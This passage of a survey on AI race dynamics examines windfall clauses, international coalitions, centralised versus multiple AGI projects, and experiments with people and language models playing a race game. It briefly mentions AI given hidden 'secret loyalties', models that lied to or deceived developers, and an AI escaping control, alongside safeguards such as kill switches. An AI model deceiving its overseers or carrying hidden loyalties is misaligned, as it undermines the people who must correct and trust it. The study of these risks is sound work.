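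The deal would also leave one state in sole control of transformative AI, so it would centralise frontier development while spreading older technology more widely. A lagging state that expected the winner to overpower it would have good reason to refuse, unless it had almost no chance of winning anyway.

### Pledging the winner's profits

Competing firms could instead promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this *windfall clause* in 2020. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to the Armstrong model, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity.

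Let w be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let z be how bad a firm finds a donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). With the clause, firms behave as if enmity were

e(1 − w)/(1 − wz).

Enmity falls because winner and loser benefit equally from the donated part, so they compete only for what remains.

In the earlier example, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 chose a safety level of 0.6. Its expected payoff was 0.6 and its rival's was 0.3. Suppose both firms pledge half of the prize and z is 0.2. Enmity falls to about 0.28, which is less than the lead, so the leader can take complete precautions. Its expected payoff rises to 0.9 and its rival's to 0.65. A pledge of about 45% would have been enough to allow complete precautions.

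The leader in this example would accept a clause that makes it completely safe as long as z is below about 0.63. If it disliked the donations more than that, its loss from them would exceed its gain from safety. A leader whose lead is already large enough for complete safety gains nothing from the clause, so it has no reason to sign.

Firms may be easier to recruit before they know who is ahead. To guarantee complete safety at that stage, they have to pledge the whole prize, because the lead could be tiny. When µ is 2 and enmity is 0.5, two firms would agree to this if z were at most about 0.42. With five firms, the limit rises to about 0.67 because the larger race is more dangerous. The five would sign even if they would rather let a rival keep the money than give it away themselves.

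A firm that did not sign would still benefit from the others' caution. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. This prevents free riding but lets any firm block the agreement, including one comfortably ahead.

Once firms learn their positions, they rarely want to withdraw from a clause they signed earlier. But the winner may refuse to share the prize after the race. In the example, it could gain 0.1 by keeping the whole prize, and Bova and colleagues note that it might have enough power to disrupt legal proceedings. If firms expect the winner to break its promise, they will race as hard as before. The clause is therefore more plausible for companies under a strong government than for a contest that gives the winner a decisive advantage.

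### A coalition led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to frontier development, possibly for decades. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that anyone who builds superintelligence too early endangers everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without stopping others, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

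The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor those above 10²² and keep large groups of AI chips in facilities that inspectors can visit. It would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²² after three years, and many more outsiders could afford it.

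Countries that joined could use AI chips for permitted purposes, while outsiders would face export controls and possibly sanctions and visa bans. Under Article I of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, only parties could own or operate AI chips. Article XII would allow parties to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort against any state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed.

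These incentives might work on most countries, but they are much weaker for the two founders. If China or the United States left, no other member could impose a comparable penalty. The remaining founder could resume racing or threaten sabotage, so the coalition would be only as stable as the game between the two founders. A founder could also break out quickly, because the agreement leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that current AI can stay in use, and rely on strong verification and enforcement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether states would accept the monitoring such an agreement needs.

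The leading country would also have to prefer the agreement to racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even a country with an 80% chance of winning might join. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to each side, defeat and disaster are worth 0, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. If victory is worth 1.5, the leader expects 0.96 from racing and so prefers the agreement. If victory is worth 2, the leader expects 1.28, and the laggard would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.28. The laggard could make these concessions and still do better than the 0.32 it expects from racing.

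Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with transparency and other measures to build confidence.

### Middle powers and trade restrictions

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that middle powers might form without waiting for the superpowers. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous research, all members would respond together, with penalties rising from stricter export controls to complete economic isolation.

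The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The first countries to sign would therefore not have to pay for sanctions while the coalition was too small to have much influence. As it grew, a superpower could join to put pressure on its rival, which might then have to join too.

A coalition would spread any retaliation across its members, but a superpower could still threaten or reward them one at a time. Members also have other options. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests that a middle power could specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or use AI from several countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology and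 market power to preserve meaningful control over their own technology. That would take much less than forcing a superpower to stop frontier development.

Sanctions are also least likely to work when a superpower thinks it is close to winning. A loss of 30 from isolation would deter it from pursuing a 20% chance of gaining 100, but not a 50% chance. According to the proposal, even complete isolation might then fail. The proposal would let members claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases, which would bring back the danger of escalation in MAIM.

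### Democracies that share chips

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny both to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and defend one another. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards.

Outsiders would miss most of these benefits, so the free riding that keeps treaties small would be less of a problem. In the ten-player example, chip access worth more than 1.5 would keep every member in. But members that stay for the chips will not necessarily slow down. Amodei wants the coalition to manage AI's risks and to contain and outcompete repressive regimes, so it could be stable while its members raced against everyone else.

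The coalition's control over chips would have the same weakness as a cartel's. The more successfully members restricted supply, the more an outsider would pay any member willing to sell. The United States, the coalition's likely leader, has already relaxed its own restrictions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported in January that President Trump was easing a ban on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

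In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system that escaped control, could harm coalition members even if it came from outside the coalition. Verification has to reach wherever the risks are, and countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan would therefore include rivals from the beginning, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. He grants that this is hard, since the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 after years of negotiation.

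If a single outsider can cause the catastrophe, excluding China leaves the main danger in place. Including China would mean sharing chips with the coalition's strongest rival, or offering it some other benefit large enough to make it join.

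## Arguments for one project, several, or a mixed design

The coalition models help to explain who would join an agreement, but not whether the members should build AGI together or how they would share control of it. Researchers mostly study these questions through informal strategic analysis, in which they list an arrangement's effects, judge the direction and rough size of each, and weigh them against one another. This lets them consider espionage, bureaucracy and political power together, which few formal models could do. But they do not prove that the arrangement is an equilibrium, and people who agree about each effect may still disagree about the net effect.

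### Racing at home and with China

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether the West should centralise AGI development, either by merging its projects, which in practice are mostly American, or by shutting down all but the leading one. Under its definition, several strictly regulated projects would not count as centralised.

A single project would have no domestic competitors, but Forethought thinks this might not reduce racing by much, because teams within the project could still compete and regulation could limit racing between several projects. Competition also has some benefits, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and, if customers can tell the difference, make safer products.

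Some evidence counts against the last of these benefits. In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, an online copy of the note, two participants became less confident in that benefit after several companies released models that blatantly lied and people used them anyway. A co-author of the note then wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

The effect of a single American project on racing with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. Pooling computing power could lengthen the lead, giving the US more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to delay the American one by blockading Taiwan. Suppose the US is six months ahead, gains four months from pooling and loses two to bureaucracy. If China gains three months by responding, the American lead shrinks to five.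 If China gains only one, the lead grows to seven. Even then, a government that had centralised development to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

### Speed, bureaucracy and theft

A merged project might not be faster. One commenter argues that thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and debugging determine how fast a project advances, so a national project would probably be run worse than the best of several companies. Another cites nuclear fusion, where progress slowed after government funding concentrated on one reactor design, the tokamak. Others reply that fusion had to wait for better magnets and computers, and that the difficulty more likely caused the centralisation than resulted from it.

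Some supporters of centralisation would welcome a delay because it would leave more time for safety research. One of the note's authors prefers targeted delays, since general inefficiency can also make safety work less competent. A single project might more easily delay at the right moment. With no domestic rival to overtake it, it could pause to investigate signs that a model was deceiving its developers.

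Centralisation would also affect the risk of theft, because a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. A commenter supposes that attackers have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. If they instead divide their efforts among three projects and have a 33% chance against each, their chance of at least one success is 70%. Three projects would be as secure as one only if the chance against each fell to about 21%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and the difference would be smaller if one flaw exposed all three projects.

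Forethought replies that security only has to be good enough, and that the US government could probably protect several projects. A single project might also attract earlier and more determined attacks, because its creation would show China how important the US thought AGI was. It could employ more people than the projects it replaced, which would give attackers more people to bribe or deceive. For example, three laboratories with 100 staff each might become a national project with 1,000. Forethought therefore thinks that centralisation is more likely to stop theft by weaker groups than theft by China.

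### Access and concentrated power

Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects would, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. No competitor would force it to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world might have to use weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the government, since a President can give one project more attention than each of five.

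In the extreme case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control. Its members might give the AI *secret loyalties*, meaning hidden tendencies to serve them. Experts at rival companies would be well placed to discover such loyalties. But Forethought grants that fierce competition could also give executives an excuse to skip safeguards.

A commenter objects that a monopolist would have a strong incentive to sell access, because it could charge very high prices. Forethought replies that the monopolist could sell weaker models at a large mark-up and use the best ones to extend its lead.

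Forethought concludes that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear. Its best guess is that centralising would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, but it thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

This guess depends partly on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Forethought puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose that centralising would cut the chance of losing control by a fifth but, if people kept control, would raise the chance of a dictatorship from 5% to 10%. If the chance of losing control starts at 10%, centralising raises the chance of one disaster or the other from 14.5% to 17.2%. If it starts at 40%, centralising lowers that chance from 43% to about 39%. Two people who agree about how centralising affects both dangers could therefore disagree about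 whether to centralise, because they differ on how likely people are to lose control in the first place.

### More chances of disaster, or of success

Each extra project adds another chance that someone builds a dangerous system, even if nobody hurries. A commenter compares this to drawing balls from an urn in which some are catastrophic. If each project independently has a 5% chance of building a dangerously misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a related problem, the *unilateralist's curse*, in which several developers can each take a risky step and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone.

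The urn argument assumes that one bad system can do more harm than good systems can prevent. The commenter defends this by pointing to engineered pandemics and the ease of killing or extorting people. A co-author of the note replies that a single good project might save the rest by finding and sharing a way to align AI, providing convincing evidence that standard training is dangerous, or showing that careful development can be profitable. The commenter doubts that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors.

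Suppose that each project has a 40% chance of making its system safe. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, but the chance that all five do is 1%. Five projects are much better than one if a single safe system can protect everyone, and much worse if a single unsafe system can cause a catastrophe. The author thinks the first case is closer to the truth for the next few years, but that this could change once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. If all five projects used the same safety methods, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and their number would matter less.

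### Is centralisation inevitable?

Some people want to design a single project now because they think development will centralise anyway. Forethought accepts that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but argues that more than one could remain. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and still cover their training costs. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly.

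Governments can gain influence without merging companies. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies, control over computing power and national-security vetoes. He reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake.

Forethought also suggests ways to stop a leading developer from pulling too far ahead. For example, a government could make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend preparing the government to slow the riskiest research at AI companies without merging the companies. One of their criteria is that regulation should not be easy to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

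### A single project limited to training

A mixed design might keep the safety benefits of a single project while limiting its power. Under one proposal in the comments, the project would do only pre-training (the initial large-scale stage of training), safety testing and the further training that these tasks require. More than five companies would then adapt its models, build products and sell access. The project could not sell products, lobby politicians or try to influence public opinion. No other Western developer could increase the computing power used in pre-training, which would end the domestic race to do so.

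The project would gain the most from breaking these rules. It would have every new model before anyone else, and the proposal lets it train AI agents for AI research. It could secretly keep its best model and use it to develop a better one, or give one company access before the others. The companies would have good reason to complain, but they could not easily switch to another supplier. Forethought points out that a company with competitors must sell good products to survive, whereas the government sets a monopoly's limits through policy and can reverse them.

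A centralised project needs outside monitoring. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends specialised audits, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and plans for internal power grabs. These measures would do little good if the government enforcing them wanted to misuse the project.

The companies could also cheat by removing safeguards to attract customers or secretly training larger models. They would risk losing access to future models, a severe penalty as long as the project stayed well ahead. But if they had received the weights, they would still have their copies after being cut off.

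Forethought suggests another mixed design, in which several projects compete but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This would preserve more independent expertise, but the approving body would need to inspect several developers.

### An international project modelled on Intelsat

One argument for the Intelsat-style project that Forethought proposes is that the governments sharing control could resist if one of them became authoritarian. The US had a large technological lead and could have built the original Intelsat satellites alone, but it chose an international system partly to win support in developing countries during the Cold War. The members signed the first agreements in 1964, two years after Congress authorised the plan, and the system covered the world by 1969.

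The voting rules gave the US control over most but not all matters. According to Forethought, the US began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other countries. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the US also needed some European support. For some decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could not block them indefinitely. Later agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40%.

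In the AGI version, the US could make most decisions alone with its 52% of the votes. Releasing a model or its weights would need the support of two thirds of the nine founders, so any four could block it. It would also need two thirds of the votes, but the US might be able to reach that threshold alone. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but could not vote. If they bought all 23% and only countries' votes counted towards the total, the US would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%.

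The greatest danger is that the US would seize the project once it had built AGI, gaining sole control of the technology. Forethought suggests three safeguards:

- Half of the data centres would be outside the US.
- The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock a model.
- The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

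The version with footnotes, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, says the US probably would not accept the kill switches. Each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. But if the US owned half of them, its allies could not stop it from using that half. If any founder could use the kill switches alone, it might shut down the project by mistake or in a dispute. If each of nine founders had a 2% chance of doing so each year, the project would have a 17% chance of being shut down each year.

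Allies could also threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. This threat is strongest early on, because the US would need its allies less once it had enough chips to develop AGI.

Other members of an AGI project modelled on Intelsat might leave to build their own AGI, or train one in secret, though they would give up frontier chips and a share of the profits. The original Intelsat faced growing competition from domestic and regional satellite systems from the 1970s, and was privatised in 2001. Those rivals only took customers from Intelsat, but a rival AGI project could restart a dangerous race.

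Countries outside the project could gain an independent AI capability by training models above 10²⁷ computing operations without permission, but they would lose AI-related trade and the members' promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. That promise might not reassure them much if they thought the US could take over the project. They could also resort to theft, which could be easier if the project had more members. A reader commenting on the report *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubts that a multilateral project could stop the technology from spreading at all.

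In 2026, Forethought tentatively favoured an international project as the best feasible option. This does not directly contradict its earlier guess against centralising, which was about a single Western project rather than one controlled by several governments. But the author has become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

A narrower project could concentrate less power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Companies would have less reason to oppose such a project, if developers can separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones in practice.

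### A US-led partnership with allies and companies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public-private partnership between the US, allied democracies and leading AI companies. Belfield ranks it above private and national projects for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements and do not show how large the differences are.

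The partnership would start with a pilot project and decide every year or two whether to fund a larger one. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, but governments would not ban rival projects. After using the chips for training, the partnership could pass them on to licensed organisations in the member countries. These organisations could also adapt the partnership's models and sell access to them. Inspectors would monitor the organisations to prevent them from copying the models or making them dangerous.

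A company that left a joint project could keep control of its own research, but it would struggle to train a frontier model without new chips. A chipmaker might be more tempted to defect, because developers excluded from the project would pay a high price for its chips. Export controls would have to deter it from selling to them.

The US would be freer to defect than in the Intelsat design, because it would host the computing clusters, run their security and make the final decisions. The allies could object or withdraw. Their threat to withdraw would have some force while the project needed money, talent and chips for its next stage, but little once it had everything it needed to build AGI. In principle, the allies could start a rival project with Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. Belfield doubts that this threat is fully credible, because the East Asian allies depend on the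 US for defence.

Such a betrayal has precedents. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project but had no say in its decisions, and the US denied them access to the bomb after the war. More recently, according to Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, because of domestic cybersecurity concerns, and allies lost access as a side effect. Leicht concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI, though he still thinks their best option is to build leverage and secure access deals.

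Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of espionage. He argues that China would still have less to fear from the partnership than from a purely American project, because it is harder to hide a training run or plan a surprise attack when several governments are involved. But the partnership would also restrict China's supply of chips to keep it away from the frontier, which might make China feel more threatened.

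### What the race models leave out

Most of the one-shot models favour fewer developers, but they leave out the ways a monopolist could abuse its power. Much of the disagreement about centralisation comes from this omission.

The Armstrong model allows a rough comparison between one project and two. With enmity of 0.5 and µ of 4, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 12% chance of disaster, while a single team has none. Suppose that a single project might abuse its power, that this would be as bad as the disaster, and that having two projects would prevent it. Two projects would then be better if the chance of abuse were above 12%. At µ = 1, where cutting corners gives a larger advantage, this threshold rises to 42%. Someone who put the chance of abuse at 25% would therefore favour two projects in the first case and one in the second.

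Concentrated power can also make the race more dangerous. The more a winner could do to the losers, the greater the enmity between competitors and the less careful they all are. A single Western project could therefore end the race among Western developers while intensifying the one with China.

Mixed designs can reduce enmity by giving allies votes, outsiders a share of the profits and many companies access to the models. Like the windfall clause, they could therefore make a leader more careful even if the number of teams stayed the same. But this works only if the losers expect the winner to keep its promises after it has built AGI, when the other members have the least power to enforce them.

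## Experiments: how people and language models play the race

The models and arguments so far rest on assumptions about how rivals would behave. Experiments can test some of these assumptions by having people or language models play a simplified race.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online to play two companies competing for technological supremacy. The game is based on the race between safe and unsafe developers in the evolutionary models. In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe play at the same time. Safe play advances a company by 1 step and unsafe play by 1.5. Unsafe play also earns more in that round, whatever the rival does. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company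 that has gone furthest by the end wins 100 points, and tied companies get 50 each.

Unsafe choices raise a player's own risk of losing everything it earned in the race. The risk equals a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player was unsafe. If the maximum is 60% and a player was unsafe in half the rounds, the risk is 30%. Only players who win or tie face this risk, so a loser keeps its earnings from the rounds however often it was unsafe.

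Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies. 340 of them finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people. Participants received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and the prize for winning the race was worth £2. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned only the two higher levels, and added the 10% group after participants' choices differed from their model's predictions.

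### What the payoffs predict

Suppose each player is either always safe or always unsafe. The average payoffs in points are:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Both safe or both unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Both safe or both unsafe |

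An unsafe player facing a safe one gets 121.6 points if it avoids a setback. On average, this beats the 59 points from joint safety only if the risk of a setback is below about 0.515. An unsafe player facing another unsafe one gets 68 points if it avoids a setback, which on average beats the 5.4 points from playing safe if the risk is below about 0.921. Joint unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium below 0.515, and joint safety is the only one above 0.921. Between these levels, both are equilibria and the game is a stag hunt.

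The 60% and 90% groups both played a stag hunt, but playing safe requires far more trust in the 60% group. A player there should be safe only if it thinks its rival is more than 68% likely to be safe, whereas in the 90% group the threshold is 3%. Players who can respond to each other have other options, but the evolutionary model still predicts far less unsafe play in the 90% group.

### What people did

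People's choices showed no such contrast. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe action 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. Players at 90% gave up a large part of their possible bonus. Two players who always chose the unsafe action could expect about 14 pence each from the race, compared with £1.18 each for two who always chose the safe one.

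At 10%, the unsafe share was somewhat higher (64.0%). But the three groups played at different times and differed in other ways. For example, 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

Attitude to risk did not predict unsafe play either. The experiment measured it before the race by having each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

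The evolutionary model fits these results more closely only when payoffs have very little influence on whom players copy. In the best-fitting version, a player who compares itself with someone earning 10 points more has a 52% chance of copying them, barely above 50%. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that people were following the strategies in the model.

### Copying the rival and falling behind

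People's clearest tendency was to respond to their rivals. In the simpler regressions, a rival's unsafe move more than doubled the odds that a player would be unsafe in the next round, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In another analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline tendency, the estimated effect on a player who had just been safe fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that settled early into a careful or reckless pattern.

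The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, each additional step a player was behind raised its odds of being unsafe by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first move. If the player had just been unsafe, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again.

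The effect of being behind is hard to isolate, partly because unsafe moves put a player ahead. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reanalyses the same data, Pham and colleagues found that winners had made unsafe moves 16 percentage points more often than losers. A player's position therefore partly reflects how often it has already made unsafe moves. An experiment could isolate the effect of being behind by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

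The reanalysis also suggests that players' choices depended less on their position in the race than on their rival's behaviour. In the statistical model that Pham and colleagues trained to predict those choices, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight and the gap between the players 14%. Even with both, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. In a rough grouping of players by style, only 5.6% fell into the group that mainly tried to catch up.

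If laggards do take more risks, that would fit the Armstrong model, in which weaker teams are less careful when each team knows only its own capability. But Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern while exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

### A private risk and a fixed rivalry

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment cannot show how much difference that would make, because every participant had a rival and the prize was always the same. Participants who played alone, or for a smaller prize, would have provided a comparison.

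The risk in the experiment also differs from the one in most models of catastrophe, because a setback harms only the player who took the risk, and only if that player wins or ties. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a disaster harms both players whoever causes it, which is why the danger does not deter them. The experiment does not test whether people reason this way, and £2 cannot reproduce the stakes of a decision that might destroy a company or start a war.

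The players could not merge, form a coalition, agree on inspections or set up a regulator. The experiment therefore tests a race between two independent developers, without the agreements that would make an intermediate configuration last. Some of these options would be fairly easy to add, for instance by letting players pledge to be safe and pay to punish a rival that broke the pledge.

### Language models in the same race

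Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the two-company race. Each model played both companies in 30 races. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People made unsafe choices 56% of the time in the same rounds, so GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average.

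The table shows how five of these models respond to risk, compared with people and the evolutionary model. The figures for people again start at the second round.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% risk | Unsafe at 60% risk | Unsafe at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
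| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models made fewer unsafe choices as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded. Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly. It made the unsafe choice in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, as the evolutionary model predicts for those two levels.

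People also varied much more than any single language model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns. People played all eleven, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Repeated runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a sample of people, even if the averages match.

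Instructions can change a model's choices more than the rules of the game do. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher who used language models to predict how a government would act could therefore get very different answers by changing how the prompt describes its leaders.

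A model may also play plausibly without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, understood the race. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story around the game. Under the same rules, it never played unsafely in one version, but did so up to about a third of the time in others. The best of the seven models in the main comparison are much stronger than Qwen, so they may have understood the race better.

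### Three to five companies

Pham and colleagues extended the race to three, four and five companies, with the same model playing every company in a race. The prize and the risk work as before. In each round, the companies split a market worth 4 points in proportion to their speed, and each safe company gives up 1 point for safety.

If all N companies are safe, each earns 4/N − 1 points per round, which is a third of a point with three companies, zero with four and −0.2 with five. Each company's chance of winning the prize also falls as N grows. If companies always play the same way, joint safety is an equilibrium with two companies when the maximum risk is above 51%. This threshold rises to 69% with three companies, 78% with four and 83% with five. At a maximum risk of 60%, joint safety could therefore survive in a race between two companies but not in a larger one.

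The language models did not follow this pattern. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, ten for each combination of model, risk and group size.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models played unsafely most often when there were four companies, and neither became consistently safer as the risk rose. With five companies, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 20% of the time at the lowest risk and 24% at the highest.

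GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe much more often here than in the two-company race, where its average was about 55%. But the larger races also had different payoffs and longer prompts, and the study had no two-company race under matching conditions. The results therefore cannot show whether a third competitor makes a race more dangerous, or resolve the one-shot models' conflicting results about the number of rivals.

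When the prompt didn't describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 20% of the time in the lead and 33% of the time in last place, which fits the idea that laggards take risks. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it played unsafely more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). As with people, this reversal may arise because unsafe play puts a company in the lead.

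### Language models in other strategic games

A model's behaviour in one game is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 standard games. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest cooperation rate, 1.5%, although it was the safest of the seven models in the AI race. Over four generations, cooperation also fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's.

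A deadline can affect who wins as much as the choice of model does. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. These results come from only 21 games, none of them about an AI race, but they suggest that a simulated race could turn out differently if the players knew when it would end.

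*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) adds regulators and users to the developers' game and has language models play all three roles. Developers and regulators tended to behave worse when users made their trust depend on how well regulators performed than when users trusted them fully. In the evolutionary model by Alalawi and colleagues, by contrast, conditional trust helps enforcement survive. The simulation does not show which prediction holds for people, so a regulator that relied on either would be taking a risk.

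These differences would matter directly if companies or governments let AI agents negotiate for them. Replacing one model with its successor could then change how a developer responded to its rivals, even if the developer's interests stayed the same.

### A simulated security council

War games can include political details that a race for points leaves out. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised a US President. The participants first received intelligence reports that China's leaders had decided on a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

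Participants who thought AGI would give its first developer a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

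In the two-country game by Abraham and colleagues, each country also compares the value of being first with the danger of accelerating. The exercise by Predd and colleagues suggests that advisers who receive the same intelligence can disagree about both, so a country's payoffs may depend on which advisers it consults. Participants wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. They also had to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement were true. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise could not test whether China would have accepted an offer of restraint.

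## Observed behaviour: how far developers and governments fit the models

Outsiders have to infer the payoffs and the number of players in the real race from what developers and governments say and do, whereas an experimenter sets them. Outsiders had plenty of evidence in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown but kept competing.

### The frontier at the end of 2026

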